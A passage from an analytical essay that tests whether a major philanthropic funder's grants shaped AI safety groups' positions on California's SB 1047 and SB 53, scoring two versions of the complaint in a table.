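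But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, so groups that hadn't lost a donor also had reason to reconsider their positions. FTX's collapse also embarrassed effective altruists, and Colson, for one, tried to distance himself from the movement. A group might have changed its language to avoid that association rather than to please Open Philanthropy.

Several groups also had little or no earlier record to compare. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy began publishing in September 2023, and the Center for AI Safety registered its first federal lobbyist around the same time. SB 1047 came more than a year after the collapse. Earlier blog posts or draft papers by the same people may exist, but nearly all their public positions on legislation date from after the collapse.

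Good Ventures' withdrawals in 2024 are a clearer test of what happens when money stops, but they don't test whether groups' positions on AI companies follow the funder's interests. The foundation dropped subjects such as digital minds, not groups that attacked AI companies, so losing money for such work gave nobody a reason to change their opinion of SB 53. PauseAI US kept campaigning for a pause after Open Philanthropy turned it down. The Center for AI Policy was still on SB 53's list of supporters after its donors left, although its letter may have predated its loss of funding. Neither group seems to have taken up its position to please this funder.

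Redwood supported SB 1047 in June 2024 and appeared among SB 53's supporters in September 2025. Two months later, Coefficient Giving awarded it $36.6 million, and in 2026 it promised more than $70 million. Redwood took these positions before it received the grants, so the grants can't have caused them unless Redwood was hoping to get the money. Redwood also kept its main funder after backing stricter rules than Anthropic wanted.

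Redwood had been a grantee for years by then, though. Smith reports that the funder helped it get its start, so it may never have formed its opinions without considering this donor. No bill since the largest grants is directly comparable to SB 1047, and it is too early to say whether Redwood has become more cautious. It is also too early to say this of Resolution, which opened with Coefficient Giving's money and has no earlier positions to compare.

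### Scoring the two versions

The next table shows how well the results above support the 2023 claim that the money protects AI companies and the 2025 claim that it buys regulation.

| Result | The money protects AI companies | The money buys regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood, MATS and the Center for AI Safety backed SB 1047 | Strongly against | For |
| Redwood also supported the much weaker SB 53 | Weakly for | Weakly against |
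| Sponsors wanted small companies exempted | No clear bearing | Against the charge that the rules were meant to hurt start-ups |
| The leading pause campaigners rely on other donors | Weakly for | Against |
| Redwood investigated OpenAI | Against, except for protection of Anthropic | No clear bearing |
| Encode backed the same bills without a documented grant | Against | Against, since the money wasn't needed |

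The 2025 version is more accurate about the direction of the advocacy. Groups with this funder's money supported regulation that OpenAI and the technology trade associations opposed, and asked for more than Anthropic wanted. But the word "buys" implies that the groups would otherwise have wanted something else. None of the eight is known to have changed its position on a bill after a grant, though the money may have made their campaigns larger.

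SB 1047 and RAND's licensing proposal contradict the 2023 version of the complaint, because both would have imposed binding rules. Its stronger argument was about which harms get attention, and the groups' positions on these bills can't settle that. SB 1047 and SB 53 concern catastrophes, so a group could support both and still ignore biased hiring software or deepfakes. Testing the complaint would require checking which bills about present harms these groups declined to support, and whether similar groups without the money supported more such bills.
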